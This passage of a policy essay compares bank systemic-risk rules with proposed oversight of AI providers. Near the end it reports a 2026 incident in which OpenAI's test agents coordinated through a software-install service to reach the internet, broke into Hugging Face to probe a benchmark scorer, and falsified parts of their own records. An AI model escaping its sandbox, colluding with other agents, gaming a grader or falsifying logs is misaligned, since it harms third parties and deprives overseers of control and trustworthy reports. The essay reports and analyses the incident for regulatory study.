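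The receiver proposed by New Consensus could forbid a failing company from deleting its model weights and override any "kill switch" meant to destroy them. This would stop managers from destroying a valuable asset or evidence of their own mistakes. But if the model were dangerous, the receiver could use the same powers to preserve it against the advice of the people who built it. Creditors would also object to a shutdown, because the weights might be most of what they had left to sell.

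Both plans can work if they protect the service rather than a particular model. The backup could be an older model with a long record of safe use. A safety authority separate from the receiver should be able to stop any model, including the copy in escrow, regardless of creditors' losses. The receiver could still keep an offline copy as evidence, unless the safety authority judged even that too risky.

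Exit plans help in both cases. Officials will hesitate, perhaps for days, if they think that switching off a model would leave hospitals unable to sort emergency patients. They can act on weaker evidence of danger if the hospitals have shown that they can manage without the model for a week.

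## Did the bank rules work when banks came under strain?

Large banks have much more capital than they had in 2008, and no American bank on the G-SIB list has failed since the stricter rules took effect. But in 2020 governments supported the whole economy before banks' losses could mount. In March 2023 American officials rescued the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank, which wasn't on the list. That same month, Swiss officials set aside the resolution plan for Credit Suisse, a G-SIB.

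### How much stronger banks became

According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*, large international banks had €3.03 trillion of the highest-quality capital in June 2025, about two and a half times the €1.2 trillion they had in June 2011. Some of that growth only kept pace with the banks' assets, so the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which averaged 13.9%, is a better guide. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) tracked 29 of these banks from 2014 to 2025 and found that both their required and actual ratios had risen.

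It is harder to show that the special rules for systemic banks caused this. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a draft for public comment, compared G-SIBs with other banks between 2011 and 2018. G-SIBs' capital ratios rose from about 12% to 16%, on a slightly broader definition of capital. But the other banks' ratios rose too, and the differences between the two groups were mostly too small to rule out chance. Regulators had tightened the rules for all banks at the same time.

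However, the same data show that G-SIBs had capital equal to only 6% of their total assets, without risk weights, in 2018, while every other group of banks had more than 7%. A bank with capital equal to 16% of its risk-weighted assets and 6% of its total assets has an average risk weight of about 38%, so the rules treat much of what it owns as fairly safe. If those assets are riskier than the rules assume, the bank is weaker than its risk-weighted ratio suggests.

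One measure of default risk fell from 0.9% to 0.6% a year for G-SIBs and stayed at 0.9% for other banks. This improvement is again not statistically significant, and it is much smaller than the fivefold reduction in the earlier surcharge example.

The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded in its final evaluation that the reforms had made banks more resilient and brought net benefits to society. The Board had helped to coordinate those reforms, although it hired six academics to comment on its methods. It also acknowledged gaps, particularly in resolution. The average G-SIB still had about 1,200 subsidiaries in 44 jurisdictions, which would make any wind-down slow.

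Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, objects that the Board considered how capital prevents bankruptcy and discourages risky bets, but neglected how it reduces the need to sell assets after a loss. Suppose two banks each have assets of 100, one with capital of 4 and the other with 8, and each loses 1 and then shrinks to restore its old ratio. The first has capital of 3 and must cut its assets to 75, so it sells 24. The second has capital of 7 and sells only 11.5. These sales push down prices for everyone else, so a bank can do a lot of damage even if it survives. If Hellwig is right, the benefits of capital are larger than the Board estimated, and the case for requiring more of it is stronger.

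### Did the rules reduce lending?

The Board's draft found little sign that the reforms reduced lending, although banks often argue that higher capital requirements force them to lend less. Credit and the economy grew at similar rates after the reforms, and loans made up about the same share of G-SIBs' assets as before. G-SIBs lost some domestic market share, mostly between 2012 and 2015, but other lenders made up the difference.

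G-SIBs also moved towards safer borrowers in the market for syndicated loans, which several banks make together. They had previously charged less than other banks, and that gap narrowed. One would expect this if investors were subsidising G-SIBs less, so it counts in the reforms' favour even though some borrowers paid more.

The Board compared the cost of more expensive loans with the benefit of making a crisis less likely. Suppose a crisis costs half a year's output and the rules reduce its likelihood from 3% to 2% a year. The rules then save an average of 0.5% of annual output, which is a net benefit if the more expensive loans cost less than that. The Board found a net benefit under assumptions it considered conservative. But as with FSOC's cost-benefit test, the result depends heavily on a small change in probability that nobody can measure.

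Claudia Buch, who led the evaluation, said higher capital had caused "no material negative side effects". The Financial Stability Board added in the same announcement that risks may have moved to non-bank lenders. Those lenders include the private credit funds that now help pay for AI data centres. A strict regime for a few AI providers could likewise send customers to suppliers that the regulator doesn't watch.

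### 2020: a test with a great deal of help

In *Systemically Important Technology*, Werbach and Zaring recommend the bank regime partly because it "successfully managed to pass a stern test during the COVID-19 pandemic". Large parts of the economy closed within weeks, but large banks kept lending and none failed.

The Financial Stability Board was more careful, saying that banks had absorbed the shock "thanks also to" unprecedented public support. In March 2020 the US Congress approved about $2.2 trillion of aid. Under one programme, small businesses eventually received roughly $800 billion in loans, most of which the government later forgave. A restaurant that would have defaulted on its bank loan could use public money to pay its staff and rent. Central banks also bought bonds on a huge scale, which kept markets working. The Federal Reserve stopped large banks from buying back their shares.

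So most of the loan losses that the capital was meant to absorb never happened. The Financial Stability Board still had good reason to stress that banks entered the pandemic much stronger than they entered the 2008 crisis. Weak banks might have cut their lending before the aid arrived, and the American government relied on banks to hand out the small-business loans. The pandemic is decent evidence that the reforms stopped banks from making a recession worse, but poor evidence that banks could have survived that recession without help.

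### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, far less than a G-SIB. Its customers were mainly technology companies and their investors, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. When interest rates were very low, it had put much of this money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies.

Borrowers were unlikely to default on these bonds, but the bonds lost value when interest rates rose. A bond that pays 1.5% a year and has ten years left is worth 100 when new bonds also pay 1.5%, but only 76 when new bonds pay 4.5%. A bank with assets of 100, of which 40 are in such bonds, has then lost about 9.5, which is more than its capital of 8. It will still get all its money back if it can hold the bonds for ten years, but that depends on depositors leaving their money in the bank.

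Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Two days later, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used an exception for systemic risk to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The exception frees the FDIC from its usual duty to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. The FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks. The Congressional Research Service calls this a bailout of some creditors, since the banks were liquidated and their bondholders got no such protection.

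Few people had thought of SVB as systemic. Johnson (2025), a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, recalls in *Written testimony of Simon Johnson* that SVB's chief executive told a 2015 Senate hearing in writing that the bank "does not present systemic risks". Johnson was a witness at that hearing. Congress and the regulators later relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size, so SVB avoided the strictest liquidity requirements and could leave some unrealised losses out of its capital.

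Regulators proposed in March 2026 to make more mid-sized banks count such losses, according to KPMG, but the change would have covered only a small part of SVB's unrealised losses. At the end of 2022, it would have applied to about $2.5 billion of losses on bonds the bank might sell, but not to another $15 billion on bonds it had said it would hold until they matured. The bank's shareholders' equity was only about $16 billion.

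In its own review in April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers, weaker rules and supervisors who found problems but were slow to make the bank fix them. Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision at the Federal Reserve, draws a different lesson in *Modernizing financial regulation*. She notes that SVB had dozens of unresolved supervisory findings when it failed and argues that supervisors had lost sight of the most important risks. Both accounts fit the facts. With fewer findings to pursue, supervisors might have concentrated on the bonds, but this would have made a difference only if they had been willing to force a profitable bank to sell them at a loss.

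A list of systemic AI providers could miss a firm like SVB. SVB became systemic over a weekend, because depositors at other mid-sized banks saw that their own banks had similar bonds and similar customers. No score based on SVB's size or market share would have revealed this. An AI regulator would need to know which small suppliers share a base model or a security tool with many others, since a failure at one might make customers abandon them all. It would also need a way to protect hospitals that depend on a supplier it had never considered listing.

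### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a G-SIB, the kind of bank the rules were for. It had a resolution plan, and its ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets was 14.1% at the end of 2022. But its customers had stopped trusting it after years of scandals and losses. They withdrew 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of that year, and the run resumed after SVB failed.

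On Sunday 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS, the country's other G-SIB, would buy Credit Suisse. The deal depended on the state:

| | Billion Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Central bank loans with a government guarantee | up to 100 |
| Further emergency central bank loans | up to 100 |
| Government cover for UBS's losses on some assets, after the first 5 | up to 9 |
| Price UBS paid Credit Suisse's shareholders | 3 |
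| Special bonds that the regulator wrote off | about 16 |

UBS gave up the government guarantees that August, and taxpayers lost nothing on them. But taxpayers had taken a very large risk to prevent an outcome that the resolution plan was meant to handle. The losses also fell in an odd order, with shareholders receiving 3 billion francs while holders of the special bonds got nothing. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the bond write-off unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

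A Financial Stability Board review later in 2023 concluded that the resolution plan had been a workable alternative, though it pointed to unsettled legal questions, such as how American securities law would treat bondholders whose bonds were converted into shares. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, thought that following the plan would probably set off an international financial crisis. Her caution is understandable, since other banks were already failing and there was a willing buyer. Two years earlier, the Financial Stability Board had taken market prices as a sign that investors found the reforms credible.

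Credit Suisse's capital ratio had also made the bank look stronger than it was. In December 2024 a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's managers, but criticised the regulator for easing the capital rules for the parent company. The weakness was in how the parent financed its foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a parent values a subsidiary at 50 but has financed only 30 of that with its own capital and borrowed the rest. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the parent loses 20 more than the capital it held against it. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries fully with capital. The government estimated that UBS would need about $26 billion more, which UBS called excessive. The government also wanted stronger powers for the regulator and a permanent way to lend to a bank in resolution.

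For AI providers, the lesson about who buys a failing firm may matter more than the lesson about capital. UBS's purchase of Credit Suisse created a bank with assets of roughly twice Switzerland's annual output, so the country replaced one too-big-to-fail bank with a larger one. Officials would be tempted to arrange a similar sale if an AI developer were failing and the public were frightened. The most likely buyers would be a rival developer or the cloud company that rents it chips, and either sale would leave customers with fewer alternatives. A living will should therefore list acceptable buyers, and the competition authority should review that list before a crisis.

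### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

American regulators are now relaxing several of the rules. The change that has gone furthest is to the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores how risky the assets are. The ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025) describes the new formula, which took effect in April 2026. G-SIBs used to need a buffer of 2% above the 3% minimum. The buffer is now half of the bank's surcharge under the international method, capped at 1% for subsidiary banks. A parent company with a 2% surcharge therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4% instead of 5%.

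The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) argues that the old leverage ratio rule discouraged safe activities such as trading US government bonds. The ratio required as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank had a reason to prefer the loan if the ratio was its tightest limit. This is a real defect, because the ratio is supposed to be a backstop and works badly as the main rule.

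Johnson objects to the change, arguing that the backstop is valuable because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of what is safe. Investors and regulators thought American mortgage bonds were safe before 2008, and European government debt before 2010. SVB's bonds would be a good third example. He says the change cuts the average requirement to about 3.8% and could reduce banks' equity by more than $200 billion. He thinks the requirement should be at least 8%.

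That last figure needs some care, because banks also have to meet the risk-based requirement. Take a bank with total assets of 100, an average risk weight of 40% and a risk-based requirement of 11.5%:

| Capital the bank needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Under the leverage ratio | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Under the risk-based rule | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **Whichever is higher** | **5.0** | **4.6** |

The leverage requirement falls by 1, but the bank can reduce its capital by only 0.4. The regulators estimated that requirements would fall by more than $200 billion at subsidiary banks but by only about $13 billion for the parent groups, so most of the capital can move within a group but can't go to shareholders. Johnson still has a point, because the subsidiaries hold the insured deposits, and capital moved to a trading business may not be there when depositors need it.

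The changes to the surcharge are not yet final. The American version multiplies a bank's activities in dollars by fixed numbers, so a bank that grows only as fast as the economy gets a higher score every year. The Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to lower those numbers once and then adjust them annually for growth and inflation. The Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, complains in *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* that the one-time adjustment is 20% although the economy has grown by 91% in dollar terms. Adjusting for all of that growth would cut scores by almost half. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants G-SIBs' capital requirements to rise instead.

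Annual adjustment is sensible, because the damage a bank can do is best judged against the size of the economy. The one-time cut is more doubtful, because the Federal Reserve chose the original numbers using assumptions that, by its own account, probably understated the damage from the largest failures. The cut corrects an error that makes surcharges too high but leaves this one, which makes them too low.

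These proposals belong to a wider package, which the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says is meant to simplify requirements and match them better to risk while keeping banks safe. 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) reports that the package would lower capital requirements by about 5%, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by as much as 20%. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote on the main capital rules that month. The September changes to the stress test shouldn't lower the average requirement but will make the test easier to prepare for.

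Johnson thinks AI makes this a bad time to let banks borrow more. He expects between two and five very capable models to survive, and he expects the investors who all consult them to buy and sell at the same time. Bank runs could also become faster than the one at SVB, which needed only social media and banking apps. He complains that regulators had not studied what these risks mean for their models of bank capital.

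### How long a crisis stays in memory

The American rules have fairly regularly weakened in the years after a crisis. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act two years after the 2008 crisis and raised its main threshold eight years later, when banks were healthy and complaining about costs. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements within months of SVB's failure, then proposed lower ones less than three years later.

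Forgetting is only part of the reason rules were relaxed. Some of the old rules had side effects that nobody had foreseen, and a regulator who never relaxed anything would end up with many bad rules. But each relaxation has an immediate benefit that banks can measure and lobby for, while the harm is a slightly higher chance of a crisis that may be ten years away. Even a series of changes that are each reasonable can leave the rules weak overall.

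Rules for AI providers would be more exposed to this kind of weakening than bank rules, because no AI provider has yet caused damage on the scale of 2008. Supporters would have to defend requirements for spare chips and rehearsals against a disaster that most voters had never seen. If the rules worked, they would also prevent the disasters that would show they were needed. Congress could make the rules harder to weaken by putting the main requirements in the law and making the regulator publish an estimate of the added risk before it relaxes a rule.

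That conflicts with one of Mehta's safeguards against abuse, which is for AI laws to expire unless Congress renews them. An expiry date limits how long a government can misuse its powers over AI companies. But it also means the rules lapse if Congress doesn't vote, so a company that wants weaker rules doesn't have to persuade Congress to repeal them. A better compromise would be to let the intrusive powers expire, such as the power to seize a company or demand its weights, but make permanent the duties to keep spare capacity and test backups.

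## Which existing laws already do some of this?

No country has passed a law that singles out AI providers because of the damage their failure would do. The nearest equivalents are in Britain and the European Union, where financial regulators can directly supervise a technology company if enough banks and insurers depend on it. Newer laws in the EU and some American states cover frontier developers, but they address the harm a model might cause while it is working.

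### Suppliers to British finance

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that relying on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies more directly. Parliament gave regulators that power in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025. But as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* points out, the rules apply only to firms that the Treasury has designated. They therefore covered no firms for the first 18 months.

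The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if it thinks a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten "the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) lists two factors the Treasury must consider: how much the services matter to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them.

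Unlike FSOC under its proposed guidance, the Treasury doesn't have to estimate how likely a supplier is to fail, so it can designate Amazon's cloud business without arguing that Amazon is in trouble. There is also no numerical threshold that a supplier could stay below to avoid designation.

Designation takes about six months, which is quick for financial regulation but slow for a market that changes as fast as AI. The regulators normally recommend a supplier, which then has about three months to respond. The Treasury decides within roughly another three, without a vote in Parliament.

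A designated supplier's duties concern its service, not its finances. Under the regulators' rules it has to:

- set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and test whether it could stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions
- rehearse its response to a major incident with some of the financial firms that rely on it
- report serious incidents to the regulators and to the customers they affect
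- give the regulators a written self-assessment every year
- plan how it would end a service in an orderly way or transfer it to someone else

The scenario tests are the closest equivalent in current law to the stress tests for AI providers described earlier. However, each supplier sets its own limit and tests itself separately, so the results might not show that two suppliers were counting on the same spare computing power.

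The regulators can also require a review by outside experts, as they already do with banks (Claims Journal, 2024). But their penalties are weak. They can criticise a supplier publicly or restrict it from serving financial firms, but they have no legal power to fine it. Banning Amazon from serving banks would cause the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent. The threat of a ban is most believable against suppliers that banks could easily replace, which are the least likely to be on the list.

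The regime avoids one problem with the bank list, which is that lenders may read designation as a promise of rescue. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that designation is not the same as authorisation, the licence that a bank needs. The rules also stop a supplier from presenting its designation as official approval. Lenders therefore have little reason to read it as a promise of rescue, especially since the regime provides no money for one.

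### Who is on the British list

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added five more suppliers, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026): BlackRock, whose Aladdin software other investment firms use to manage their money; the data company Bloomberg; and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment or other financial technology.

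Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Google trains frontier models, but the Treasury designated its cloud subsidiary, and the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. The Treasury tells each supplier by letter which services those are, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the regime covers a bank's use of Gemini through Google's cloud. Even if it does, the rules are about keeping the service running, so a provider might comply even if its model often gives wrong answers.

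In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence but expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, told Computer Weekly that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia".

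By December the Treasury had done the cloud part of what the committee wanted. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the committee welcomed the July list but said the government might have to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. If a bank uses a model mainly to write software, an outage delays its programmers but customers can still pay their bills, so it would be hard to call the outage a threat to the financial system. That would change if AI agents began to make payments or trade on a large scale. The Bank of England denies that it is taking a "wait and see" approach. Its Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets, and the Bank is developing simulations with foreign regulators to learn when trading agents might all trade in the same direction.

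### The EU's list

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to manage their technology risks, report incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. It also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and markets, designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly.

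ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities chose the first group. They combined the registers, then assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in financial firms' critical or important functions, and how easily those firms could replace it. Suppliers could respond in writing before the final decision. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

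The registers could also reveal indirect dependencies that a score based on direct customers would miss. If thousands of firms use the same format to record their suppliers, and the companies that their most important suppliers rely on, supervisors can find links that no single bank would notice. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

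Supervisors can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, they can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for every day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with revenue of €73 billion a year, or €200 million a day, the maximum is €2 million a day, or about €365 million over six months.

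A supplier can ignore a recommendation without paying a penalty. National regulators could then order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, but such an order has the same weakness as the British ban. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* also reports doubts among financial firms about the EU's power over American technology companies. DORA gives a critical supplier from outside the EU a year to set up a subsidiary there, but an American supplier can keep its engineers and important decisions in the United States.

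### Will AI developers be next?

Supervisors at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 thought that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that DORA could eventually apply to AI providers. But the supervisors gave no timetable and announced no designations. DORA requires them to update their list of designated providers every year, yet reports of the conference still referred to the 2025 list of 19, which doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

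AI developers might want a supervisor because they already face many of the demands of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) through their customers' contracts. In July 2026 the three European Supervisory Authorities issued a statement on the risks that frontier models pose to financial firms' technology. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* explains that the statement puts no new duties on developers. But the statement sets out what regulators expect of financial firms, and Goodwin predicts that these firms will ask developers much more detailed questions about how models fail, which subcontractors the developers rely on and what happens in an outage.

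DORA already requires financial firms to include some of these protections in their supplier contracts, including terms on continuity, inspections, the return of data and the right to leave. Suppliers that support important functions must also take part in threat-led penetration tests, in which hired experts imitate real attackers. One industry speaker at a March 2026 seminar, summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), valued these tests as practice in reacting and recovering, and wanted frequent drills that include senior managers.

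A developer might prefer one expert supervisor to hundreds of banks that each ask slightly different questions. Designation wouldn't free the banks from their own checks, but it could make those checks easier to satisfy.

Unlike a list, contracts can cover a small supplier that no supervisor would think of designating. But they depend on bargaining power. A large bank may be able to get inspection rights from OpenAI, but a small insurer will probably have to accept the standard terms.

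Neither approach would have prevented the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A British or EU supervisor can make a provider prepare for disruption, but it can't cancel an order from the American government. The Commons science committee said in July that the US restrictions showed even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). At most, a supervisor could have checked in advance that banks had a tested alternative, preferably from outside the United States.

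### What "systemic" means in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which is much less like the bank rules than its name suggests. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that others build on the model.

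The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The research agent in Mehta's example was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 30 times the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its performance on tests or its number of users. It presumes a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

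Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models' weights from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign. Someone at the top of the company oversees risk, and managers are responsible for the risks they create. Other staff support and monitor those managers, and auditors or similar staff check whether the arrangement works. The developer must give all these people enough money, information and computing power. Banks divide up responsibility in much the same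 way.

None of these criteria measures how much damage a model's absence would do. If the hospital supplier from the earlier scoring example trained its own model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, the law wouldn't presume that the model was systemic, even though hospitals couldn't replace it within a week. Yet a laboratory that had just released a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be covered even if it had no customers yet. The count of business users comes a little closer, but it doesn't account for how quickly those businesses could switch to another model.

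As with plans for winding down a provider, the aims of preventing harm and keeping services running can conflict. Withdrawing a model that helps people make biological weapons may be the best way to comply with the AI Act, but for a bank that depends on the model, the withdrawal is the kind of disruption that DORA requires it to prepare for. The AI Act counts serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, so a developer might have to report an outage that caused it. But the Act doesn't require the developer to keep a model available or help customers replace it.

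### American states and the federal government

Since 1962, the Bank Service Company Act has given American bank regulators a power similar to the British one. They can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the bank did the work itself. They don't publish a list of critical suppliers, and the law wouldn't help them oversee a developer whose customers are mostly outside banking.

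California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks for each new model. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. An outage wouldn't count, even if it did more than $1 billion of damage. All covered developers have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

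New York's version, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report. It also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. That office would be well suited to developing resilience rules if the legislature wanted them.

The federal government has gone further with much less law. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licences. But the government issued the export-control order against Anthropic that same month, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at its request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

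That description seems fair, because a developer that has watched the government take a rival's models off the market will not consider testing optional. Banks need licences too, but they can read the conditions in advance. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework.

A company also has fewer ways to object to export controls. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation as a SIFI, and a supplier in Britain gets months to argue its case. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so the government can act within hours. That speed would help if a model were dangerous, but export-control law doesn't require officials to find out which hospitals or banks depend on a model before they restrict it.

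### Existing laws and the four bank tools

| Law | Designation | Extra capital | Stress test | Living will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Nine suppliers, four of them cloud companies | None | Suppliers test their own services | Plans to end or transfer a service |
| DORA | 19 suppliers, including cloud companies | None | Penetration tests for important functions | Exit terms in customers' contracts |
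| EU AI Act | Models, not firms | None | Tests of a model's behaviour | None |
| California and New York | No list, but stricter duties above a revenue threshold | None | Developers publish how they test | None |
| US federal framework | No published criteria | None | Government tests before release | None |

No law in the table requires an AI provider to hold extra capital or, as a substitute, spare chips. None requires joint tests of whether providers could take on a failed rival's customers. The British plans for ending a service are the closest equivalent to a living will, but no regulator could take over an insolvent cloud company and run it long enough to carry out such a plan.

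The British and EU regimes also protect only the financial system. If banks come to depend on a model for payments, supervisors can designate its developer, and hospitals that use the same model may benefit from the extra testing. But supervisors can't designate a supplier that serves only hospitals, even if every hospital in the country would have to turn patients away without it.

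## Where does the comparison with banks break down?

The British and European rules for critical suppliers aim to keep services running, so they would have done little about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, while OpenAI was solvent and its products were working normally.

### Harm from a solvent company

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they left each other messages through a service for installing software, then used the same service to reach the internet.

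The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. OpenAI's customers lost neither data nor service.

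California sued OpenAI in November, after the Hugging Face hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

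A solvent bank can also do harm, for example by laundering money, but the special rules for G-SIBs are mostly about failure. *Systemically Important Technology* also focuses on failure, comparing technology platforms to a city's electricity network, which people notice when the lights go off. In the July incident, OpenAI's services kept running. Hugging Face could be harmed without being OpenAI's customer or lender, and the model mainly responsible had no customers. A regulator who scored providers by how many organisations depend on them would have missed this risk.

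The case for protecting customers from the loss of a service still stands, but rules written only for that purpose would leave out some of the worst harm an AI provider can do. A systemic-provider regime would need a second ground for designation, based on what a company's models can do and how well the company contains them.

### What an auditor can check

A bank's assets always equal its debts plus its capital. If a bank overstates its loans by 10 and reports its debts correctly, it also overstates its capital by 10, and an auditor can discover this by asking the supposed borrowers. Mehta points out that AI capability has no such accounting identity. A group's capability also isn't the sum of its members' capabilities. In July the agents pooled work from separate tests and reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have underestimated the group.

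Audited accounts can mislead as well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the document that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. It showed a loss of about $80 billion, although the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The loss arose because Anthropic had become more valuable and had to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares. A reader can trace the $80 billion to its cause because accountants agree on what the number measures, but there is no such agreement on what a safety score measures.

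METR's investigation of OpenAI was close to an audit, but it also shows how far AI oversight is from bank supervision. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. They couldn't read all of the records, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR's staff were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, whereas bank examiners don't need an invitation.

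A law could fix that last weakness, and the California case suggests why it should. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI writes that its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, Hugging Face told OpenAI, and that OpenAI has refused to give details of all its incidents. An inspector with access to the logs could probably establish quickly how OpenAI found out.

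Without an agreed unit, regulators can't have a safety ratio as dependable as a bank's capital ratio, but they can still inspect. They can check whether test agents really have no route to the internet and measure how long an escape goes unnoticed. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alarm came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

### Share prices and insurance premiums

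Investors reprice a bank's shares and debt every day, which can warn a supervisor of trouble. Mehta wrote in July 2026 that no market prices the risks of an AI laboratory this way. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has had a daily share price since that November, when it began trading on the Nasdaq after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

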